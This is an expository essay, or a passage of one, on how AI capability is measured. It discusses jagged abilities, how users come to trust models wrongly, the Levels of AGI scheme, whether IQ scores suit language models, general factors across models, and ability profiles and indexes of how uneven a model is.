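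The others had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked sufficient, but the notes contained details that changed the answer.

| Group | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70% |
| GPT-4 with an introduction to prompts | 60% |

The researchers chose this task because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often such losses happen. A current model might well read the notes properly, but the finding about people is less likely to go out of date. Experienced consultants accepted a wrong answer to a problem that most of their colleagues solved unaided, and the extra instruction did not prevent this. Graders rated the AI groups' written recommendations more highly, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

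### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how such misplaced trust arises. They showed people a question and whether a respondent had answered it correctly, then asked how likely the same respondent was to get a different question right. They collected almost 19,000 judgments across 79 kinds of task.

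People's judgments followed a predictable pattern. For instance, someone who sees a correct answer to a college physics question will become more confident that whoever gave it can do simple arithmetic. Language models did not fit these expectations well. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

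A stronger model can leave its user worse off than a weak one if the user trusts it with more tasks and mistakes are serious enough. In an invented example, a weak model makes so many visible mistakes that its user trusts it with only 10 easy tasks, and it gets all 10 right. A stronger model impresses the user, who trusts it with 50 tasks, and it gets 46 right. If a right answer earns one point and a mistake loses one, the stronger model scores 42 and the weak one 10. If a mistake loses 20 points, the stronger model scores 46 − 80 = −34, while the weak one still scores 10.

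### The price of not seeing the gaps

In the model of jagged intelligence described earlier, Gans works out what this uncertainty costs. A user gains 1 from a perfect answer and loses more as the error grows:

value = 1 − error / q

Not using the tool is worth 0. The number q is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and low when the stakes are high.

The average error within a gap between mastered tasks is one-sixth of the gap's length. Suppose q = 1, so that a gap of 6 units is just tolerable on average. In the earlier example of gaps that alternate between 2 and 8, the average gap that users meet is 6.8, so the tool's value is 1 − 6.8/6 = −0.13. The plain average of 5 gives 1 − 5/6 = +0.17, so the tool looks worthwhile on a benchmark even though a sensible user who can't tell the gaps apart will refuse it. A user who can tell them apart will use it only in the short gaps,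 which contain 0.2 of the tasks, for a value of 0.2 × (1 − 2/6) = +0.13.

| Gaps | Value suggested by the plain average | Value to a user who can't see the gaps | Value to a user who can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | +0.17 | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| 1 and 4 | +0.58 | +0.43 | +0.43 |

In the second row, the model has mastered twice as many tasks. Both gaps are short enough to accept, so seeing them no longer helps. Gans concludes more generally that better models and better information about their weak spots complement each other while a tool is too unreliable to use blindly, and become substitutes once it is reliable enough to use that way. If mastered tasks are scattered at random rather than in this regular pattern, the gaps users meet are on average twice as long as the average gap.

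Users can learn from experience where a tool fails, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways. A new release may also change where the tool fails before anyone has mapped the earlier failures. Models that decline when they are unsure show users some of these failure points directly. Checking also helps, by raising q. A mathematician with a proof checker can use a model that is usually wrong, because a false proof wastes little more than the time it takes to run the check.

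### In defence of expertise levels

Expertise levels do predict performance well within a bounded, thoroughly tested task, most clearly in chess. The standard rating formula gives a player rated 400 points above an opponent an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10⁻¹), or 91%, and it works for computers as well as for people. A chess program's inability to play bridge doesn't make its rating less meaningful. Likewise, "better than generalist physicians at diagnosing simulated cases" is a meaningful description of MAI-DxO.

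Human experts are narrow too. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players chess positions for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct the board. A master remembered far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. In medicine, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka reported in 1978 that a doctor's success on one case poorly predicted the same doctor's success on another. Medical exams now include many short cases for that reason.

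This defence is a good reply to the complaint that no system deserves to be called an expert unless it is good at everything. It is a weaker defence of "PhD-level" as a general description, because people know roughly where a human expert's knowledge ends, so a patient doesn't ask a cardiologist about a contract. But GPT-6 Astra made its mistake with the token limit in the middle of a research task, where a user would have expected a model so good at mathematics to be competent.

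### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to formally define levels of expertise for AI. It ranks systems by comparing them with adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
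| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The scheme rates generality separately. A narrow system is rated on one task or a clearly defined set of tasks, so AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a narrow virtuoso. A general system must reach its level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 the DeepMind team rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI but acknowledged that it already performed above that level on some tasks.

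Keeping the two ratings separate prevents the common mistake of raising a system's general level because of a brilliant result on one task. But an uneven system's general level depends heavily on what counts as "most", and the scheme doesn't specify the list of tasks or the required share. A system that reaches the 99th percentile on six tasks out of ten and the 30th on the other four is a virtuoso if six tasks are enough, but not even competent if eight are required. A system at the 60th percentile on all ten is competent under either rule.

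Mollick runs into the same difficulty with Claude Fable 5.2. He defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and concludes that the model "almost" qualifies. Users can at least infer from his own term for it, "Jagged AGI", that the model has gaps, but not where they are.

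## What an IQ score would mean for a language model

An expertise level describes how well a model does at one kind of work or on a list of tasks. An IQ score is a single number from a short test that is meant to indicate how well someone will do at almost any mental task, and for people it does this reasonably well. Websites now publish IQ scores for language models too, but the same score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

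### How an IQ score gets its meaning

An IQ test has no natural unit. Solving 26 puzzles out of 35 means little until we know how other people did. The publisher therefore tries the test on a large sample that represents the population, usually with separate results for each age group. This step is called norming. The publisher then turns each raw score into a z-score and rescales it so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15:

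IQ = 100 + 15z

If people solve 20 of the puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of 4, then someone who solves 26 has a z-score of (26 − 20) / 4 = 1.5 and an IQ of 122.5. On a bell curve, 68% of people score between 85 and 115, and 2.3% score above 130.

An IQ score is a person's position in a group, not an amount of intelligence, so someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with 70. The same performance also gets a different score when the comparison group changes. In the 1980s, James Flynn showed that people in many countries had been gaining about three points a decade on IQ tests. At that rate, an average person from 1950 would score about 85 against the norms of 2000 with the same answers.

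### Why a short test can stand for much more

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils' results in several subjects at an English school. Those who did well in classics usually did well in French (a correlation of 0.83) and even in music (0.63). Later researchers almost always found the same pattern. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

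Spearman attributed the pattern to a single underlying ability, which he called g, the general factor. Statisticians estimate g by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people, typically 40% to 50%.

Because of these correlations, a short test can help predict performance on many tasks it doesn't include. If someone has an IQ of 130 on one test, two standard deviations above average, and another test correlates with it at 0.5, the best guess for their score on the second test is 2 × 0.5 = 1 standard deviation above average, or 115. A combined score from ten such tests correlates with a new one at about 0.67, so a combined score of 130 raises the best guess to 120. These guesses are averages, and individuals often do much better or worse.

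Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes a statistical g, which summarises the correlations, from a causal g, such as the brain's speed or efficiency, which would explain them. The prediction works either way, as long as the correlations hold in the person's group.

### The argument against an IQ for models

The case against giving a language model an IQ has three premises:

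1. An IQ score predicts other abilities only because those abilities go together in the people who supplied the norms.
2. Scores from two groups are comparable only if the test measures the same thing in the same way in both, a condition called measurement invariance.
3. Nobody has shown that IQ tests meet this condition for people and language models.

If all three are right, a model's IQ doesn't tell us what the same number would tell us about a person.

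### A program with an average IQ

An IQ score can predict very little about a test-taker outside the group that supplied the norms, as a small program shows. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that recognised common types of IQ question, such as number series, and applied a suitable rule to each. Using a list of some 25,000 words, it averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests and beat the human average on eight of them, though it could do nothing else. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, a much wider spread than expected from a person.

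People can also raise their scores without becoming more able. In 2007 Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues pooled 64 studies of people who had taken a test more than once, and found that scores improved least on the parts most closely related to g. Through practice, people had learned how to do the tests, which is roughly what Sanghi and Dowe had taught their program.

In 2011, after IBM's Watson computer had beaten two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy!, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that experts write a new set of IQ tests for machines. Ilić and Gignac describe two levels of this challenge. At the easier level, programmers could add data and methods once they knew what the test involved. At the harder level, the machine could use only what it already had. Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied in a 2012 paper, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*. They cited the small program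 as proof that a machine could pass an IQ test without being intelligent, and wanted tests that suited any kind of system, with difficulty defined mathematically instead of by human performance.

IQ tests also leave out tasks that nearly everyone can do, because a question that 99% of adults get right doesn't help to rank them. The tests therefore miss the elementary tasks where a model's most surprising failures occur.

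However, a language model is a much better candidate for an IQ than Sanghi and Dowe's program, because nobody writes it a rule for each type of question. Ilić and Gignac suggest that modern models meet the harder version of Detterman's challenge to some extent. A system that finds the pattern in puzzles it has never seen probably has an ability that is useful elsewhere. Measuring how useful requires testing many models, because we can't infer it from correlations measured in people.

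### Measuring the same thing in both groups

Psychologists write measurement invariance as an equation. Leaving out random error, a person's score is

score = τ + λη

where η is the person's ability in standard deviations from the average, τ is the score at average ability, and λ is how much the score rises with each standard deviation of ability. The test is invariant if τ and λ are the same in both groups.

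A failure of invariance can make a model look more or less able than it is. In the 35-puzzle example, τ is 20 and λ is 4. Suppose a model of exactly average ability gets eight extra puzzles right because they were in its training data. Its τ is 28, so the human norms give it an IQ of 130 instead of 100. Now suppose none of the puzzles were in the training data, but the model's score depends half as much on ability because it processes the pictures poorly. With a λ of 2, a model two standard deviations above average solves 24 puzzles and gets an IQ of 115 instead of 130.

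The condition sometimes fails even between groups of people. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reported that, in several datasets on rising IQ scores, the tests had not measured quite the same thing in different generations. This helps explain why few psychologists conclude from Flynn's figures that earlier generations were intellectually disabled.

Some comparisons don't require invariance. "This model solved more of these puzzles than 99% of people" can be true however the model solved them. Invariance matters when someone uses the results to infer an underlying ability, which is the purpose of an IQ score.

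### From 64 to 136

Most of the evidence about whether models meet this condition is indirect. Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that human tests rely on unstated assumptions, such as that the test-taker has not memorised large parts of the internet. The website Tracking AI gives models both a published test in the style of the one from Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs, and a set of questions that it keeps private. Comparing the results can show how much that assumption matters.

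The difference between scores on published and private tests used to be very large. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* gives GPT-4o a score of 95 on the published test and 64 on the private one. The two tests may not be normed in exactly the same way, but 31 points is about two standard deviations, and an obvious possible explanation is that the published questions were in GPT-4o's training data. Neither score describes GPT-4o well. Clinicians treat an IQ below about 70 as one sign of intellectual disability, yet GPT-4o could write a competent essay on almost any subject.

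By July 2026 the difference between scores on the published and private questions had become much smaller. *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, reports that two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, scored 136 on the private questions and Claude Fable 5 scored 130. *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网, reports that models had already passed 140 on the published test. GPT-5.6 also scored 136 in a version that received the puzzles as pictures, so trouble seeing them no longer seems to lower its score. Both results weaken the case that these tests measure something quite different in models than in people.

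Other evidence points the other way. People with an IQ of 136 would score about 118 on average on another mental test that correlates with IQ at 0.5, which is better than 88% of people. In the same month, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the average human tester on the games of ARC-AGI-3, even after OpenAI fixed the harness that made it forget its reasoning. About one person in twelve with that IQ would also fall below average on such a test, so this result is only suggestive. But it fits the earlier examples of models that do very well on one test and poorly on another.

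The structure of abilities may also differ between models and people. Ilić and Gignac expected models' scores to form the same groups that psychologists find in people, with separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, specialist knowledge, and reading and writing, all related to a general factor. The data did not fit this arrangement. Knowledge and reading merged into one factor, and the others could not be separated from the general one. This doesn't prove that models differ from people, because knowledge and reading are also hard to separate in people, and the available reasoning tests were not very good.

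Researchers have tested this more directly with personality questionnaires. In 2023 Tom Sühr and colleagues found that language models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted, and that their answers did not form the usual five dimensions of human personality. Puzzles with one right answer are less open to this problem than questions about oneself, but the result still shows why a test that works for people needs checking again before anyone uses it on models.

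### An IQ of 107 that describes neither ability

Morris and colleagues published z-scores for two Gemini models, which we can convert to the IQ scale by multiplying each score by 15 and adding 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro's +1.99 in competition mathematics becomes about 130, and its −1.02 in visual reasoning about 85.

| | Competition mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 130 | 85 | 107 |
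| Gemini 3 Pro | 134 | 107 | 121 |

An IQ of 107 suggests that a person is slightly above average at most things. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far above average at one of these tasks and well below average at the other, so anyone who used the score of 107 to predict its performance would have been wrong about both.

People have uneven scores too, but rarely by this much. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, the difference between a person's two z-scores has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.5) = 1. A gap of three standard deviations in either direction, like Gemini 2.5 Pro's, would then occur in about one person in 380. Gemini 3 Pro's gap of 1.8 would occur in about one in 15. By this rough estimate, the profile went from very strange to mildly unusual in one model generation, at least on these two tests.

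The estimate is rough partly because Morris and colleagues used different reference groups, people in general for the visual puzzles but entrants to the AIME competition for mathematics. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* provides a way to correct for this difference. It estimates that one American in 600 in each year group qualifies for the AIME, which corresponds to a "Math-IQ" of 144 on a bell curve. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than about 98% of that group. If the qualifiers are the best one in 600, the model's performance is a one-in-26,000 result, or a mathematical IQ of about 159.

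Its average would then be 122 instead of 107, although its answers would be the same. The correction would also make the gap between the two abilities much larger.

### One dimension across many models

The best evidence for a single score comes from studies that test models in place of people. If models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, a score can predict a model's other abilities without human norms.

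Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They used twelve tests, ranging from school arithmetic to law and medicine. Every test correlated positively with every other, at 0.73 on average, which is well above the usual figure for people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the differences in scores between models.

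Some of that strength comes from the tests. Half of them had 300 questions or more, so luck had little influence on the scores. People would tire long before the end of a test that long. For the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the twelve tested spatial ability, and all used only text, so they left out visual perception, where models have their most persistent elementary failures.

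Later studies also found one dominant dimension. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported that it explained roughly 80% of the differences among public models, and that the top three together explained about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) repeated the analysis with 156 models, and Krakauer did so with 19. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tests, including some that involve images or long tasks on a computer.

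| Study | Models | Tests | Differences explained by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because one dimension can more easily explain most of the differences when a study uses fewer tests. If every pair of k tests correlates at r, the largest dimension explains (1 + (k − 1)r) / k of the differences. At a correlation of 0.5, that is 60% for five tests but only 51% for forty. The percentage also depends on which tests are chosen, and the 2026 study of 156 models treats the 75% partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

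*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work by Ryan Burnell and colleagues on 29 models, which found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning rather than a single one. *ADELE technical blog* cites this as a conflict with Ilić and Gignac. But comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so a general factor could still underlie the separate ones.

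### Why the general factor doesn't make models less jagged

A general factor can exist across models however jagged each model's capabilities are. The invented z-scores below compare three models with people.

| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Middling model | +1 | −2 | 3 |
| Strong model | +2 | −1 | 3 |

The model that is best at mathematics is also the best at visual reasoning, and the worst at mathematics is also the worst at visual reasoning. The correlation between the two abilities is 1, so a single dimension explains all the differences between the models. Yet measured against human norms, each model is three standard deviations better at mathematics than at visual reasoning. Correlation is calculated from how far each model is from the models' average, so a weakness that all of them share doesn't affect it.

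We also can't tell from the factor what goes on inside a model. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that correlations like Spearman's can appear without any general ability. If there are 1,000 unrelated small skills and each test draws on a random 500 of them, any two tests will share about 250, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, which is close to the real figure for people. The scores would produce a strong general factor even though nothing in anyone's head corresponded to it.

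Epoch AI draws a similar distinction for models. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but the abilities still improve together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

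A small second dimension in the Epoch data provides a clue. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks and comparatively bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on coding agents, but this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics, as it might have in the deep world.

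This "Claudiness" was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence. It has also partly faded. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models were still better at software than their overall level suggested, but that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had almost closed the gap in mathematics. The improvement may have come from extra work on mathematics or from skills carrying over from other areas, and nobody can tell which without knowing how Anthropic trained the models.

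### Children of different ages

If you test children between the ages of 5 and 15, those with bigger feet will tend to have larger vocabularies, because both feet and vocabularies grow with age. Comparing models of different ages creates a similar problem. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes abilities correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated.

Krakauer corrected for this trend by estimating how much each benchmark score rises with a model's release date and analysing only what was left. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each benchmark. After the correction, the main dimension explained 77% of the variation instead of 90%. So the trend inflates the general factor but doesn't create it, at least in this sample of 19 models.

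Krakauer also analysed the models by period. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, one dimension explained 92% of the differences on four benchmarks. Among four models from after September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, it explained only 64%. This would make sense if reinforcement learning had improved mathematics and code faster than general knowledge, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish it.

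Models of the same age are not independent cases either. Many open models are versions of a few originals, such as Meta's Llama, with a little extra training, and even rival companies use much of the same text and similar methods. Testing thirty versions of Llama is more like testing one person thirty times than like testing thirty people. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent cases is

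n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of models, m the number in each family and ρ the correlation within families. For 600 models in 20 families of 30, with a correlation of 0.8, it gives about 25.

Ilić and Gignac tried to address the problem and got similar results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models. To reach the smallest sample, they finally removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters, but models with quite different names can have nearly identical training. The general factor is probably real, but it describes systems that companies have built from similar materials for similar customers, and it might not hold for a model built in another way.

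### What a single number is still good for

A single score for a language model is much easier to defend if it doesn't compare the model with people. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most developed example. According to Epoch AI, it combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026 and can rank models that never took the same test, provided that other models' results link the tests. If model A took an old benchmark and model C took a new one, the scores of model B, which took both, show how much harder the new one is. The index assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, much as Rasch's formula assigns each question a difficulty, and rates each model at the capability level that best fits all its scores.

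Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both are meant to capture a broad ability behind many tasks. GPT-5's score of 150 looks like an IQ but isn't one, because the scale was not normed on a group of people. It is set by two arbitrary values, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

The index can predict how well a model will do on benchmarks similar to the ones in it. Across the benchmarks that Epoch AI compared, the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of models was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for different kinds. Some of this agreement again comes from comparing old models with new ones, so the index will be worse at distinguishing two models released in the same month. In summer 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, each with a margin of error of about three points,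 so the scores were too close to show which model was more capable.

It also helps track progress over several years, during which any one benchmark becomes too easy. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. That comparison assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so claims about the speed of progress are less secure than claims about which model is ahead.

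Even a sound index doesn't show which abilities improved. Between June and November 2025, the score of Google's best model rose from about 146 to 153. On the two human-normed tests above, nearly all of the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro was in visual reasoning, which rose by 1.5 standard deviations, while mathematics rose by 0.3. Someone choosing a model for mathematics would have learned little from the seven-point rise.

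Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* presents them as a way to see how much a model's score depends on the choice of benchmarks. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Like the general index, these scores compare models only with one another, so a model can rank first in mathematics and still make mistakes that no mathematician would.

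## Capability profiles in place of a single number

A capability profile gives a model a separate score for each ability, so that a strength in mathematics can't hide a weakness in vision. Whoever makes one has to choose the abilities, decide what counts as a good score on each, and find a way to compare scores across abilities. Most attempts still use people as the standard, though some do so less visibly.

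### An index of jaggedness

Besides calculating z-scores for two Gemini models, Morris and colleagues proposed a way to measure how uneven a whole profile is. They first limit extreme scores:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

where C is a ceiling, such as 3. A z-score of 1.2 stays the same, but 8 becomes 3 and −5 becomes −3. Without a ceiling, a single task at which computers vastly outperform people, such as multiplying long numbers, would dominate the result. And if a task is so hard that nearly everyone scores zero, the human standard deviation is also close to zero and a model's z-score can be enormous.

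The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the limited scores:

J = √(Σ(z′ − m)² / N)

where m is their average and N the number of tasks. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a J of 0.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +1.99 on competition mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles. The average is about 0.49 and each score lies about 1.50 from it, so J is 1.50. With only two tasks, J is always half the gap between the scores.

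| | Competition mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The profile became more even because the newer model improved most where the older one had been weakest.

Few people would have a J of 0. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, a person's z-scores on them typically differ by about 1, which makes J about 0.5. Across many such abilities, J would be about 0.7. Morris and colleagues compare models with the average of many people, so the index makes models look more peculiar than a comparison with individuals would.

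### What changes the index

J depends on which people supply the norms, and for mathematics they were competition entrants. Compared with all Americans of the same age, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be nearly four standard deviations above average in mathematics, by the rough correction used earlier for IQ. With a ceiling of 3, its J would rise from 1.50 to 2.01, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.91 to 1.26. Gemini 3 Pro would still have the more even profile, but the values of J are quite different.

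The choice of tasks matters just as much. Suppose a model scores +2 on every mathematics test and −1 on every vision test. With one test of each kind, J is 1.5. It falls to 1.2 with four mathematics tests and one vision test, and to 0.9 with nine and one. The model is the same throughout, so a developer could make its profile look smoother by adding tests of what it already does well.

A test's maximum score also affects J. The mathematics competition has 15 questions, so a perfect score gives a z-score of +2.50. A perfect score on the visual puzzles gives only +1.57, because people average 64% of the maximum on them, compared with about 42% in the competition. A model with perfect scores on both tests would therefore have a J of 0.47.

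The ceiling on z-scores can hide real differences too, as these invented models show.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | J without a ceiling | J with a ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above people everywhere | +4 | +7 | +12 | +20 | 6.06 | 0 |
| Far above people, with one ordinary ability | 0 | +7 | +12 | +20 | 7.29 | 1.30 |
| Close to average everywhere | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

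With the ceiling, the first model looks perfectly smooth, although it is much further ahead of people on some tasks than on others. This may not matter to a user who only wants to know where the model is worse than a person. It matters more for early warning of dangerous abilities, which Morris and colleagues also have in mind. If a model is three standard deviations above people at finding security flaws, the index will not change however much better it gets at finding them. They acknowledge that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest tying it to a human percentile or using a measure of spread that is less sensitive to extremes.

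To make the choice of tasks less arbitrary, they describe three frameworks:

| Framework | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | Memory, reasoning | Short lists already exist | May miss abilities people lack, and may not predict useful work |
| Practical skills | Writing, coding | Easy for users to interpret | One official list has about 14,000 skills, and work changes |
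| Deployed impacts | What customers actually use models for | Relevant to economic policy | Unstable, and always behind events |

A framework narrows the choice of tests, but somebody still has to pick them and decide how much each one counts. The most detailed framework so far is based on cognitive abilities.

### Ten abilities from a theory of human cognition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of research into how people's test scores correlate. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, is a co-author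 of the paper.

Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10% of the total.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
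| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The profile is much more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing memories, which includes remembering the ending of a user's novel from one day to the next. It also got none for avoiding invented facts, which is part of retrieving memories. These scores are from October 2025, and the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher, at least on avoiding invented facts.

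Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide a model's weakness by relying on one of its strengths, a practice they call "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't store memories may reread a very long record of earlier work, and one that misremembers facts may search the web. The adapter that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning during the ARC-AGI-3 games might also count as a contortion. A profile of the network alone should exclude such workarounds, but a profile of the product should include them.

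### How far to trust the ten categories

The theory's success with people doesn't show that its categories suit models. It groups abilities by how they vary from one person to another, and Ilić and Gignac looked for similar groups in models' scores but did not find them. *A Definition of AGI* also cites published criticism of how well the theory describes people.

Even if the theory is right, it leaves many decisions open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory, which has nothing to do with AI, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and declare a pass. It argues that anyone who publishes a score should disclose those decisions. It also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether a system's performing well when prompted is enough.

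Small changes to the list of abilities can affect the total. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from an earlier version of the theory, in which storing and retrieving long-term memories were a single ability. Merging those two here and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally raises GPT-5's total from 57% to 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues also left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, to measure the mind rather than the body. Adding those six to the original ten, with a score of zero for each, would reduce GPT-5's total to 36%. Leaving them out is reasonable for a language model, but it excludes the bodily skills that Moravec thought would be hardest for machines.

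Other teams have drawn up different lists from much the same literature. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also use ten faculties, and propose measuring each with tasks hidden from developers. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, use 14 domains with 91 subskills, including moral reasoning and cultural competence. They also sorted 15,934 papers on language models by the abilities studied. Reasoning was a main subject of 21%, while six of the 14 domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. Profiles based on any list will therefore be least certain for the abilities that researchers have neglected.

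Adding up the scores also hides weaknesses, because a high score in one area makes up for a low score in another. This conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' own comparison of a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. They admit that a system could score 90% and still be severely impaired because it stored no memories, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

A different kind of average can penalise weak abilities:

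M = (Σxᵖ / N)^(1/p)

where x is the score on each ability, from 0 to 1, and N the number of abilities. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and a smaller p gives more influence to the low scores. With p at 0.5, GPT-5's total falls from 57% to 49% and GPT-4's from 27% to 15%. As p approaches 0, both totals fall to zero, because each model has at least one ability with no points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a rescoring along these lines. No value of p is correct for every purpose, since a missing ability may ruin one job and be irrelevant to another.

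### Rating what each question requires

The scores discussed so far depend on how hard the questions are. A model can get 90% on one reasoning test and 13% on another with the same reasoning ability. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) address this by first rating how hard the questions are. Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study that found no level of difficulty at which models reliably avoided errors.

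The method has four steps:

1. Write a scale for each of 18 demands, from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. Eleven are general abilities such as logical reasoning, five are areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is.
2. Have a language model rate every question on every scale.
3. Give the questions to the model under test, and plot its success rate against each demand.
4. Read off the level at which it succeeds half the time. This is its ability on that scale.

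A classic puzzle about false beliefs shows how the ratings work. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look requires keeping track of what she knows, so the puzzle may get a 4 for understanding other minds but a 0 for reasoning about quantities.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a common rating for each. GPT-4o's agreement with those common ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

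Most questions make several demands at once, so Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale using only questions where no other demand is higher. For Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability score was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability score would stay the same because its success rate at each demand level would not change.

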